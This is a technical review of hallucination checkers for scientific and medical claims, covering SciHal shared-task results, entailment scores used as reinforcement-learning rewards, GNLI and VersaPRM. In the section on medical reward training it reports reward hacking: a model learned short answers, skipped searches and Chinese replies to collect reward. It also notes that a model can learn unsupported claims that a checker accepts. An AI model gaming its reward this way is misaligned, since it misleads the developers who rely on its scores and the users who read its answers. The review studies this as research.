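Random guessing would score about 0.34. Treating one specialist's labels as predictions of the other's gives a score of about 0.54. A specialist would score higher against the final labels, which drew on both specialists' opinions, but a perfect score is unrealistic.

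### The entries

Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, compared several methods on the half of the test set used for the public leaderboard:

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.58 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.57 |
| ModernBERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.56 |
| SciBERT-NLI, fine-tuned | 0.35 |
| DeBERTa's unadapted NLI scores plus SciBERT text similarity | 0.34 |
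| The same, with SciBERT fine-tuned first | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted with two examples per label | 0.45 |

DeBERTa had already been trained on about 885,000 pairs from five general NLI collections, including MultiNLI. The closest test of direct transfer used its scores without further training it on SciHal. A separate model was trained to predict SciHal labels from those scores and a measure of similarity between claim and abstract, but it did no better than guessing. No entrant reported the score of an NLI classifier used without any SciHal training, so the competition does not show how much accuracy such a classifier loses.

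The winning entry, *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025), took a majority vote of three fine-tuned classifiers, one DeBERTa and two ModernBERT models, which each scored between 0.56 and 0.57. The second-place entry, *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims by Combining Prompting Strategies* (Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi, 2025), had Llama-3.1-70B write a justification and a label, then trained a simple classifier on the numbers in the model's last layer. The classifier raised the score from 0.49 to 0.59 without changing the language model.

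Le and Dang (2025), in *A.M.P at SciHal2025*, prompted OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to choose among eight detailed labels (entailment and seven types of error), then merged these into the competition's three labels. They did not train any models. Crivoi and Uban (2025), in *SciBERT Meets Contrastive Learning*, fine-tuned SciBERT with an extra objective that makes the representations of matching claims and abstracts more similar.

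| Team | Method | Public half | Private half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schopf and colleagues | Vote of three fine-tuned classifiers | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B with a trained classifier | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Galimzianova and colleagues | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Le and Dang | Prompted o3-mini | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Crivoi and Uban | Fine-tuned SciBERT | 0.51 | 0.56 |

With 500 claims in each half, a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the top four entries are too close to rank with confidence.

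Schopf and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning clearly beats prompting. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o scored 0.43 with a prompt that defined the labels but gave no examples. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts lowered its score to 0.44, because it rejected whole claims over small unsupported details that the annotators had let pass. Le and Dang's result with o3-mini shows that the conclusion was too general. They used both a different model and a different prompt, with an example of each label, so it is unclear what caused the improvement.

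### Scientific vocabulary and general inference training

The gap between DeBERTa's 0.58 and SciBERT-NLI's 0.35 cannot establish that broad inference training matters more than scientific vocabulary. According to Galimzianova and colleagues, all four of their classifiers, including SciBERT-NLI, had already been trained on general NLI data. DeBERTa is also a larger and newer model.

SciBERT-NLI's score is also suspiciously close to what guessing would give. Crivoi and Uban's SciBERT reached 0.51 on the same half of the test. Their extra objective explains little of that score, since ordinary fine-tuning gave a macro F1 of 0.60 on held-out training claims, compared with 0.63 for the full method. SciBERT-NLI's poor result may therefore be due to that particular version of the model or its training run.

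Tests on human-written claims have had conflicting results on how much specialist vocabulary matters. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) used SciFact, a collection of claims about biomedical findings that experts wrote and checked against abstracts. After fine-tuning on 484 pairs, PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical papers, had an AUROC of 0.81, while DeBERTa, this time without general NLI training, had 0.58. Training DeBERTa first on general-interest answers with errors written by ChatGPT raised its AUROC only to 0.61.

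Without SciFact training, the detector trained on ChatGPT's errors did little better than chance on scientific claims, which differed from its training data in both subject and kind of claim. Its AUROC fell from 0.98 on its original task to 0.52 on SciFact, where its accuracy and F1 were exactly what flagging every claim would produce. The SciFact test had only 106 pairs, but the difference between PubMedBERT and DeBERTa is large even for a sample of that size.

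Specialist pretraining did not help in *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether statements in information-science papers faithfully describe the work they cite. SciBERT had a macro F1 of 0.52 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.55 for BERT-large, a larger, non-specialist model. SciBERT's pretraining may have covered less information science than biomedicine. To separate the effects of specialist vocabulary and inference training, researchers would need to fine-tune models of the same size on SciHal, with and without each kind of earlier training.

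### Why 0.75 became 0.58

The fine-tuned DeBERTa had a weighted F1 of 0.75 on 360 claims held out from the training data, but only 0.58 on the test set. Most of this drop probably comes from the choice of test claims rather than from overfitting. About 58% of the training data came from the easier batch, where the first specialist and Elsevier's detector had agreed, and the test set had no such claims.

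Cao and colleagues found that their trained classifier was 87% accurate on the easier batch and 62% on the disputed one. Weighted by each batch's share of the training data, those figures average about 77%, almost the same as DeBERTa's 76% on held-out claims.

Scores fell by about as much for models with no SciHal training. The table shows the scores of Le and Dang's prompted models on the training data and the public half of the test set, with DeBERTa's held-out score for reference.

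| Model | Training data | Test set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.75 (held-out claims) | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Le and Dang developed their prompts on the training data, which may have slightly inflated the figures in the first column. But the prompted models were never given the thousands of labels, so they cannot have memorised them.

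The disputed claims were also more useful for training. When Schopf and colleagues trained DeBERTa on only the easier batch, it scored 0.50, compared with 0.57 on only the disputed batch. Training on both gave 0.56, so adding the 2,092 easier examples did not help. A developer with a limited budget for specialists could reasonably spend it on claims where a lightweight detector and a first reader disagree, then use a random sample to measure performance.

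The scores of 0.75 and 0.58 don't predict performance on ordinary Scopus AI answers, which contain no planted errors and aren't selected for disputed claims. The organisers also split the data by claim, so every test question had already appeared in training. Performance on new questions could be lower.

The classifier's confidence scores were little help in spotting its errors. Crivoi and Uban report an average confidence of 0.89 over 1,000 predictions, with only 17 below 0.60. They describe these as predictions on validation claims, but their validation set had only 539 claims, so the 1,000 were probably the test set. If so, the classifier was overconfident by roughly 30 percentage points or more, and abstaining when confidence fell below 0.60 would have avoided very few mistakes.

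### Unsupported claims that pass as supported

Galimzianova and colleagues also counted DeBERTa's errors on the 360 held-out claims. The axis labels on their error matrix appear to be swapped, since only the arrangement below matches their reported precision and recall.

| Correct label | Predicted entailment | Predicted unverifiable | Predicted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (134) | 106 | 13 | 15 |
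| Unverifiable (89) | 29 | 53 | 7 |
| Contradiction (137) | 17 | 7 | 113 |

DeBERTa labelled 29 of the 89 unverifiable claims (33%) as entailment, compared with 17 of the 137 contradicted claims (12%). A verifier that accepted every claim with that label would accept 152 claims, of which 106 (70%) were supported.

The planted errors probably make these results better than they would be in ordinary use. The held-out data has more contradictions than unverifiable claims, and DeBERTa catches contradictions far more often. A research assistant may be more likely to add an unsupported detail than to reverse a finding. If all its bad claims were unverifiable, the verifier would miss about a third of them.

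One held-out claim was that all water sources are likely to contain antibiotics at harmful levels. The cited abstracts report antibiotic contamination only in engineered aquatic environments. The specialists labelled the claim a contradiction because it overgeneralises, but DeBERTa, Qwen and the program that used DeBERTa's unadapted scores all labelled it an entailment.

People also found this boundary difficult. Of the disputed claims, the second specialist labelled 611 unverifiable, but the first had labelled only 234 of those unverifiable and 254 entailed. Schopf and colleagues also found that very similar claims had received different labels. When a claim added information missing from the abstracts, annotators sometimes chose "unverifiable" and sometimes "contradiction", even when their justifications were nearly identical. As on MedNLI, fine-tuning can teach a classifier the annotators'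 habits, while a prompted model follows the written definitions.

### Small classifiers and open language models in 2026

One comparison suggests that ordinary entailment classifiers perform far worse than open language models. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested four models on 2,035 human-written claims without fine-tuning any of them on the task. DeBERTa, trained on MultiNLI and two other general datasets, had a macro F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Mistral 7B.

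Much of that gap comes from how the researchers turned DeBERTa's probabilities into a verdict. All four models received the five most relevant sentences from the source. DeBERTa judged each sentence separately, and the researchers added up its entailment and contradiction probabilities, giving more weight to more relevant sentences. With $S_{\text{ent}}$ and $S_{\text{con}}$ for the two totals, the score for support was

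$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{S_{\text{ent}}}{S_{\text{ent}} + S_{\text{con}}}$$

A score of at least 0.52 meant "support", a score of 0.48 or less meant "contradict", and anything in between meant "not enough evidence". The formula leaves out the neutral probability. One claim was labelled "support" even though 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, because slightly more than half of the remaining 3% was entailment.

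DeBERTa therefore detected only 5% of the claims that lacked evidence. In 61.5% of its errors on these claims, the neutral label had more than 90% of the weighted probability. The researchers had chosen the rule on development data that contained no such claims, so ignoring the neutral label did not lower its score there. A rule that used the neutral probability would have avoided many of these errors but also rejected some supported claims.

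The results from the two source datasets fit this explanation. On the SciFact claims, which all had evidence for or against them, DeBERTa was 74% accurate and the language models were between 70% and 78%. On CliniFact, a set of claims about clinical research, DeBERTa fell to 27%, while the language models scored between 79% and 84%. All the claims without enough evidence came from CliniFact, so the change of subject may also have contributed to DeBERTa's drop. Language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are clearly better than this DeBERTa pipeline, but the study does not show that they beat a fine-tuned classifier. On SciHal, the same Qwen3-8B scored 13 points below fine-tuned DeBERTa.

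A fine-tuned classifier's advantage can also be misleading. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a biomedical relative of BERT, on SciFact. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for prompted GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. But Kumar used only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so claims labelled as lacking enough evidence came with no evidence sentences. The classifier could identify that label from the empty field, and its F1 on it was 1.00. On the other two labels, its F1 averaged 0.81, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o.

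When Kumar tested the SciFact classifier on HealthVer, which pairs health claims with real but sometimes inconclusive evidence, its macro F1 fell to 0.32. BioLinkBERT trained on HealthVer's 10,590 examples reached 0.82, far above GPT-4o's 0.53. With enough suitable labels, a small classifier could beat a much larger prompted model, although stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5.

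In citation-checking experiments by He and colleagues, newer language models outperformed the best small classifiers, but the nine prompted models and nine fine-tuned classifiers had the same average macro F1, 0.56. The prompted models varied much more, from 0.36 to 0.69, and five of them beat the best classifier's 0.60. These figures come from only 144 test statements.

Improving the evidence made as much difference as improving the model. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite each statement to isolate what the cited paper was supposed to show, then search the paper for relevant sentences. This raised the fine-tuned classifiers' average to 0.56, from a best of 0.44 without rewriting. It also removed most of their cost advantage, because the search accounts for most of the expense with either type of model. Checking 10,000 citations would cost about $110 with a fine-tuned classifier and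 $114 with GPT-5-nano.

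## Entailment scores as a training reward: a medical question-answering experiment

In the cases so far, a checker judged text that a language model had already written. Developers can also use a checker during training, by rewarding the model for claims that the checker labels as supported. The checker's errors then do more harm, because the model can learn to write unsupported claims that the checker accepts.

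In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) tried four checkers as the source of the reward for training a model to answer medical questions. One checker, a medical language model, labelled over 97% of claims neutral, so it contributed almost nothing to the training. A small classifier trained on MedNLI gave a useful mix of labels, but nobody tested whether they were correct. The differences in answer quality are too small to establish which checker worked best.

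### The reward rule

The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,513 questions, some from patients and some from research abstracts. For each question, the model searched a collection of medical abstracts, textbooks and reference articles, then wrote several answers. Training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

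The reward starts with a base score between 0 and 1. An exact match with the reference answer is worth 0.583, word overlap up to 0.25, and length up to 0.167, with full marks for length from 80 characters. The checker then splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages. A supported claim earns the checker's confidence in its verdict, a neutral claim earns nothing, and a contradicted claim loses 1.5 times the confidence. With $B$ for the base score, $C$ for the average over the claims and $P$ for a penalty on very short or badly formatted answers, the reward is

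$$R = B\,(1 + C) - P$$

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the model's answer makes three claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective at lowering blood pressure in some people. | Entailment | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Paracetamol is usually a safer choice. | Neutral | 0.8 | 0 |
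| The combination carries no risk to the kidneys. | Contradiction | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The average is $-0.3/3 = -0.1$. If the answer gets full marks for length and has a word overlap of 0.2, which is typical of this experiment, the base score is 0.217 and the reward is $0.217 \times 0.9 \approx 0.195$. If the checker had called all three claims neutral, the reward would have been 0.217.

Deleting the second and third claims would raise the average to 0.9 and the reward to about 0.41, if word overlap stayed the same. Even with no word overlap, the reward would be 0.32. The rule therefore rewards one safe claim more than a fuller answer. Ji and colleagues multiply the two scores so that support cannot make up for a wrong answer, but the credit for length weakens this protection.

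### The four checkers

The MedNLI classifier is a fine-tuned PubMedBERT and was 84.1% accurate on MedNLI's own test. The medical language model is Meditron, with 8 billion parameters. Its verdict depends on the log-probability it assigns to each label as a continuation of the text.

The table shows the support rate, which is the share of claims labelled as entailment, and answer quality, measured by BERTScore. BERTScore compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer by meaning. Both measures are averages over four test sets with 1,479 questions in total.

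| Checker used in training | Splits the answer | Judges the claims | Support rate | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | Sentence by sentence | Meditron | 0% | 0.599 |
| MedNLI classifier | Sentence by sentence | PubMedBERT | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Meditron | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 |
| None (before training) | – | – | – | 0.538 |

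Without extra safeguards, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini learned to get reward through shortcuts such as giving very short answers, skipping searches and replying in Chinese.

The support rates are hard to compare because the paper is inconsistent about which model judged the claims. The main text treats the 54.0% for the model trained with the MedNLI classifier as that classifier's own verdicts, which would mean the rates came from different judges. The limitations section says GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout. GPT-4o-mini found 80.1% of claims supported in the answers of the model trained with Meditron. If it also produced the 54.0%, training with the MedNLI classifier led to less well-supported answers than training with Meditron, which had stopped working as a checker.

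### Why constant verdicts remove the signal

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. It turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in a group gets the same checker score $C$ and there are no penalties, each reward is the base score times $1 + C$. The average and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, which cancels out, so the advantages are the same as they would be without a checker.

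This happens when Meditron labels nearly everything neutral. Ji and colleagues describe the result as a "zero RL gradient", but that applies only to the checker's contribution. The base score still distinguished between answers, and BERTScore rose from 0.538 to 0.599. A checker that fully accepted every claim would be just as uninformative, so a high support rate doesn't show that the reward is useful.

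The paper presents the collapse as surprising because Meditron is accurate on balanced tests, and cites an accuracy of 81.2%. That figure comes from the same team's earlier work, *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), and is for a version of Meditron fine-tuned on verdicts from GPT-4.1. The checker in the training experiment had no such fine-tuning, so the figure does not show that it was accurate.

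Nor was that test balanced. The fine-tuned Meditron had an F1 of 92.9 on neutral claims, 46.3 on entailment and 23.4 on contradiction. Let $c_E$, $c_N$ and $c_C$ be the shares of all test claims that it correctly gave each label. They add up to the accuracy, and the definition of F1 supplies a second equation:

$$c_E + c_N + c_C = 0.812, \qquad \frac{c_E}{0.463} + \frac{c_N}{0.929} + \frac{c_C}{0.234} = 1$$

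Both can hold only if $c_N$ is between about 0.70 and 0.77. So at least 70% of the test claims were neutral, and a program that always answered "neutral" would have been at least 70% accurate.

A model could still do well on a truly balanced test and collapse in training, because the inputs differ. A slight preference for the word "neutral" has little effect when a short premise clearly settles the question, but it can make every verdict "neutral" when the evidence is long, incomplete or only loosely related.

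Incomplete evidence was a large part of the problem. The original set-up cut the retrieved text to 256 tokens, leaving a sentence or two of each passage, so neutral may often have been the correct verdict. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased Meditron's support rate from 0% to 35.7%. Using GPT-4o-mini to split answers into claims raised the rate only to 37.5%, but using it to judge the claims as well raised the rate to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

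Ji and colleagues conclude that the collapse is specific to log-probability scoring, because the MedNLI classifier gave varied verdicts without these repairs. The scoring method probably contributed, but it is unclear how much. The hybrid checker also uses GPT-4o-mini to split answers and Meditron to judge them, yet its support rate was 75.8% in the main comparison, about twice the 37.5% in this one.

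### How far the ranking holds

The authors rank the MedNLI classifier above GPT-4o-mini for answer quality because of a 0.009 difference in BERTScore. The classifier leads the collapsed checker by 0.001. Each score comes from a single training run, and the runs differed in length. The MedNLI-trained model beat the GPT-trained one on all four test sets, but testing on more questions cannot show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

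Two runs with almost the same reward give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. In one, the model could read the checker's verdicts but they didn't affect the reward, and it scored 0.576. In the other, Meditron's verdicts counted toward the reward but were nearly all neutral, and the model scored 0.605. Both runs limited searches and checks according to the difficulty of the question. The gap of 0.029 is three times the gap that the ranking is based on, although the models also read different feedback, which may explain part of it.

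The paper also reports results with other checker weights (a factor that multiplies $C$) and other language models:

| Model in training | Checker weight | Meditron | MedNLI classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | – | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | – | 0.545 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 0.597 | 0.521 | 0.437 |

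At a weight of 1, the MedNLI classifier beat GPT-4o-mini with all three language models, which is some evidence for the ranking. (A second set of results gives 0.565 instead of 0.582 for Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o-mini.) The order reversed at the other two weights. Ji and colleagues accept that the 0.009 gap could be noise but still call the order robust, which these results do not support.

The Meditron column is harder to reconcile with the idea of rewarding entailment. The collapsed checker scored the same as the MedNLI classifier on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly higher on Qwen3-4B and much higher on Llama. Its verdicts had almost no effect on the reward, so there is little evidence that working verdicts improved the answers. However, BERTScore may miss a benefit because it measures similarity to a reference answer, not support from the retrieved passages.

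### From patient histories to health questions

A classifier trained on medical text can still be out of domain when it checks medical answers. MedNLI pairs short hypotheses with single sentences from patients' histories. In the training experiment, the hypotheses are sentences from a model's answer, and the premise is a block of research abstracts and textbook passages. One question in the paper is whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease. To check the answer, a classifier that was trained on MedNLI to draw conclusions about one patient has to compare a general statement about a disease with published findings.

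The premises are also much longer than MedNLI's. The classifier was trained on inputs of at most 256 tokens, while the retrieved text can run to 768. Its 84.1% accuracy on MedNLI is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy here. The authors use "calibrated" to mean only that the classifier does not give almost every input the same verdict, and they do not report calibration error.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report human judgements of the verdicts. On the test questions closest to the training data, the support rate was 29.5% with the MedNLI classifier and 77.1% with GPT-4o-mini. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether the MedNLI classifier was too strict, GPT-4o-mini was too lenient, or the answers really differed that much.

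Training an entailment classifier on medical text may make it only slightly better as a reward. BERTScore was 0.600 with the MedNLI classifier and 0.591 with a DeBERTa classifier trained on general text, a difference within the likely noise. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in *MedAgent-R1*, measuring how well a system's evidence summaries matched lists of claims written by physicians. F1 was 58.7 when training rewarded only correct answers, 79.5 when the reward included a general DeBERTa classifier, and 82.6 when that classifier had also been trained on medical and scientific pairs. Most of the gain was therefore possible without the additional medical and scientific training.

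Their reward also differs in giving an answer credit for being correct only if every claim scores above 0.7 against its own citations, so a well-supported claim cannot make up for an unsupported one. This condition may matter more than the choice of classifier. Removing it while keeping the average entailment score in the reward raised the share of unsupported or uncited claims from 4.7% to 12.8%.

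### Human evidence from related systems

*MedAgent-R1* has the most relevant human check. Two physicians judged 300 cited claims and found 29.9% unsupported after training for correct answers only, compared with 5.2% after training with the entailment reward. This is good evidence that the reward improved support. However, the sample deliberately included extra claims that an automatic judge, GPT-5.5, had rejected. This should have raised both percentages, so it is puzzling that they are close to GPT-5.5's rates for all claims (31.8% and 4.7%). The physicians were checking GPT-5.5, not the DeBERTa classifier used in the reward.

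*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a PubMedBERT classifier trained on MultiNLI and MedNLI to reward explanations of heart diagnoses. The premises came from intensive-care notes, which are much closer to MedNLI than research abstracts are. But the hypotheses were still whole paragraphs of machine-written reasoning.

For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. The same classifier was used for the reward and to measure support, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that classifier. When Tamo and colleagues measured support with a separate DeBERTa classifier, the gains across five models ranged from 1 to 16 points. They do not report how often either classifier's results matched a doctor's judgment.

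The gain in diagnostic accuracy came from rewarding correctness and format alone, which raised the Llama model's F1 from 37.0 to 57.5. Adding the entailment score lowered F1 to 54.5 but raised measured support from 56.4 to 77.0 on a scale from −100 to 100.

For questions from the American bar exam, Tamo and colleagues found no public classifier trained on legal text, so they used one trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The share of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers that were both correct and supported rose from 18.8% to 41.0%, again measured with the classifier used in training. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, with a margin of error of about 9 points on each figure.

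*MedRAGChecker* reports checker accuracy on generated claims, but mostly against another model's verdicts. Its best checker combines three fine-tuned medical language models and gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims. Its F1 was 95.0 for neutral claims, 52.8 for entailment and 41.3 for contradiction, so it was much weaker on the two verdicts that affect a reward.

GPT-4.1 is an uncertain standard for consumer questions. On claims about PubMedQA's research questions, it agreed with GPT-4o 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. On MedRedQA, whose questions come from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public, the two models agreed 32.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.13. Some of the questions in the training experiment also came from MedRedQA.

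The human evidence in *MedRAGChecker* covers 86 claims on which a text-only checker and one that also used a medical database gave conflicting verdicts. Annotators reportedly agreed with the text-only checker on 63.4% of these claims and with the other on 69.8%. Two conflicting verdicts cannot both match the same label, so the percentages should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 133.2%. At least one of them must therefore measure something else, and neither is a reliable estimate of accuracy on generated claims.

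### Counting verdicts before training

Even without a trustworthy accuracy figure, a developer can detect a collapse by running the checker on answers from the model about to be trained and counting its verdicts. Ji and colleagues would have missed the problem if they had relied on Meditron's published accuracy alone, but they would have found it by checking a few hundred generated claims.

The count has to be repeated for each model and during training, because the claims change. The same MedNLI classifier labelled 54.0% of claims as supported in one experiment and 85.3% when Qwen3-4B was the model in training. Ji and colleagues say the claim-evidence pairs were the same, but two models that write their own answers will not produce identical claims. Their conclusion that the support rate depends on both the classifier and the model that writes the answers is still reasonable.

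The overall support rate can also seem reasonable when the reward is useless for GRPO. If a checker accepts every claim about half of the questions and none about the other half, its support rate is 50%, but answers to the same question all get similar scores. A better measure is how much the checker's score varies among answers to the same question.

Varied verdicts can still be wrong. A checker that chose labels at random would pass both tests, so a developer also needs specialists to label a sample of the claims. If the specialists find that most claims are supported but the checker labels 97% neutral, the checker is wrong. If they also find little support, the checker may be right, and the developer should examine the retrieved passages first.

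## Synthetic training data from many subjects: GNLI and VersaPRM

In-domain fine-tuning needs new labels for every subject a developer wants to cover. A cheaper option would be to have language models write and label a single training set that spans many subjects. GNLI is such a training set for entailment classifiers. VersaPRM is a process reward model trained on machine-written solutions in 14 subjects.

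GNLI and VersaPRM both did better than models trained on narrower data. But GNLI's main tests contain no technical reasoning, and VersaPRM's main test measures how well its scores help to choose a final answer. Later tests show that a model can do well on that measure and still miss most faulty steps.

### How language models wrote GNLI

Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, produced GNLI's 684,929 premise-hypothesis pairs in three stages:

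1. They showed FLAN-PaLM 2, a Google language model, 18 sample texts from eight domains, such as news and shopping reviews, and had it write texts in new domains. After looking through about 1,000 results, they settled on a list of 38 domains.
2. The same model wrote premises for every domain, some short (21 words on average) and some a paragraph long (60 words).
3. Another Google model, FLAN-PaLM 540B, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. Hosseini and colleagues had first tuned this model on MultiNLI.

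The domains include medical texts, legal documents, scientific articles and research abstracts, as well as recipes, song lyrics and YouTube comments. If all domains are the same size, the five legal, medical and scientific ones together contain about 90,000 pairs.

One legal pair has the premise that any attempt to transfer rights under an agreement is void, except as the agreement provides, and the hypothesis that the agreement allows any party to reassign its rights. The label is contradiction. Most readers would agree, but a lawyer might want to check the rest of the agreement for exceptions.

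GNLI's text differs from MultiNLI's, but it keeps MultiNLI's everyday standard of entailment because the model that assigned its labels learned to label from MultiNLI. The largest classifier trained on GNLI was 91.8% accurate on MultiNLI, close to the 92.1% it reached when trained on MultiNLI itself.

Three of the researchers checked the labels on 500 pairs. At least two of them agreed on 490 pairs, and the generated label matched the majority on 80.4% of these. It matched on 89.5% of the 344 pairs where all three agreed, which implies only 59% of the 146 where one dissented. If the sample was spread evenly across domains, only about 65 pairs were legal, medical or scientific, so labels in those fields could be less accurate than the overall figure suggests.

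### GNLI on summaries, dialogue and fact checking

Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 classifiers of three sizes and tested them on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with its source. The texts are news summaries, dialogue replies, claims for fact checking and paraphrases. The table shows average AUROC, multiplied by 100. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to mislead existing classifiers, and WANLI contains pairs that a language model drafted and people revised.

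| Training data | 60 million parameters | 770 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

GNLI beat the best single alternative dataset by 6.9 points with the smallest classifier and 2.0 with the largest. Its advantage over a mixture of all three older datasets shrank from 6.7 points to 0.06. A developer who can run an 11-billion-parameter classifier would therefore do about as well with the mixture, while GNLI offers more to someone who needs a small, fast classifier. Hosseini and colleagues did not release the pairs, so anyone else would have to generate a new set.

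Results were similar when the researchers cut GNLI to the size of MultiNLI, so the number of pairs does not explain the gain. Longer premises may explain part of it. For the smallest classifier, GNLI's advantage over MultiNLI averages 14.2 points on the five summary datasets, where the premise is a news article, and 3.9 points on the other six. Training on only GNLI's short premises would show how much of the benefit comes from length rather than the variety of domains.

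The 490 hand-checked pairs test that variety more directly, because they come from GNLI's own domains. Classifiers trained on MultiNLI scored 75.3%, 82.2% and 83.3% on these pairs, from the smallest model to the largest, and those trained on GNLI scored 77.1%, 83.7% and 82.7%. Each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the results show no clear benefit from training on 38 domains. The test may somewhat favour the MultiNLI classifiers, because a model tuned on MultiNLI wrote the hypotheses.

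Results on TRUE are also weak evidence of how well a classifier checks technical reasoning. Language models wrote most of its summaries and many of its dialogue replies, but these mainly restate a source, whereas a reasoning step often draws a new conclusion. Training data closer to the task worked better still. The largest T5 scored 88.1 after training on TrueTeacher, a set of machine-written news summaries with machine-generated labels. A classifier with a high AUROC may still need a new threshold and recalibration.

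### How VersaPRM's training steps got their labels

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built VersaPRM from a model that already scored mathematical reasoning. That model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained on PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with human labels on each step. Neither VersaPRM nor the mathematics models in the study was first trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. The experiment therefore tests training on many subjects as a remedy, but it does not test the original shift from everyday sentences to technical ones.

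The new training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 solutions to each of 5,750 questions, and 84,098 solutions were usable. Zeng and colleagues then gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama each solution with the correct answer and used it to look for the first bad step. A step counted as bad if it was false, hard to verify, off topic or did not advance the solution. They labelled the first bad step negative and the steps before it positive, and discarded everything after it.

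The labelling model found a bad step in 56% of the solutions, but each solution contributes at most one, so about 90% of the 487,380 training steps have a positive label. A developer who uses VersaPRM on material with a different proportion of bad steps may need to recalibrate its scores.

Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the labelling model's verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of its verdicts that a solution contained a bad step. They estimate that about 75% of all solutions have correct labels. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the labelling prompt, agreement on the supposedly sound solutions fell from 83% to 7%, so the model must have marked nearly all of them as flawed.

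Because both changes were made together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of showing the labelling model the correct answer. The correct answer could also bias the labels, because a model given evidence that the final answer is wrong may mark a step as wrong even when it cannot judge the reasoning. VersaPRM's step labels may therefore contain a good deal of information about which answers are right.

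### Gains by subject

Zeng and colleagues measured VersaPRM by how well it helps to choose among 16 solutions to the same question. An ordinary majority vote picks the most common answer. A weighted vote gives each solution a weight equal to its lowest step score. If solution $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ and its step $t$ has the score $s_{i,t}$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \min_t s_{i,t}$$

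Suppose three solutions answer B, with lowest step scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer D, with 0.8 and 0.9. The majority vote picks B, but the weighted vote picks D by 1.7 to 0.7.

The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote and how many points each model's weights added to it.

| Subject | Majority vote | Mathematics model VersaPRM started from | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 35.9% | +1.0 | +7.9 |
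| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Health | 63.4% | +1.1 | +2.1 |
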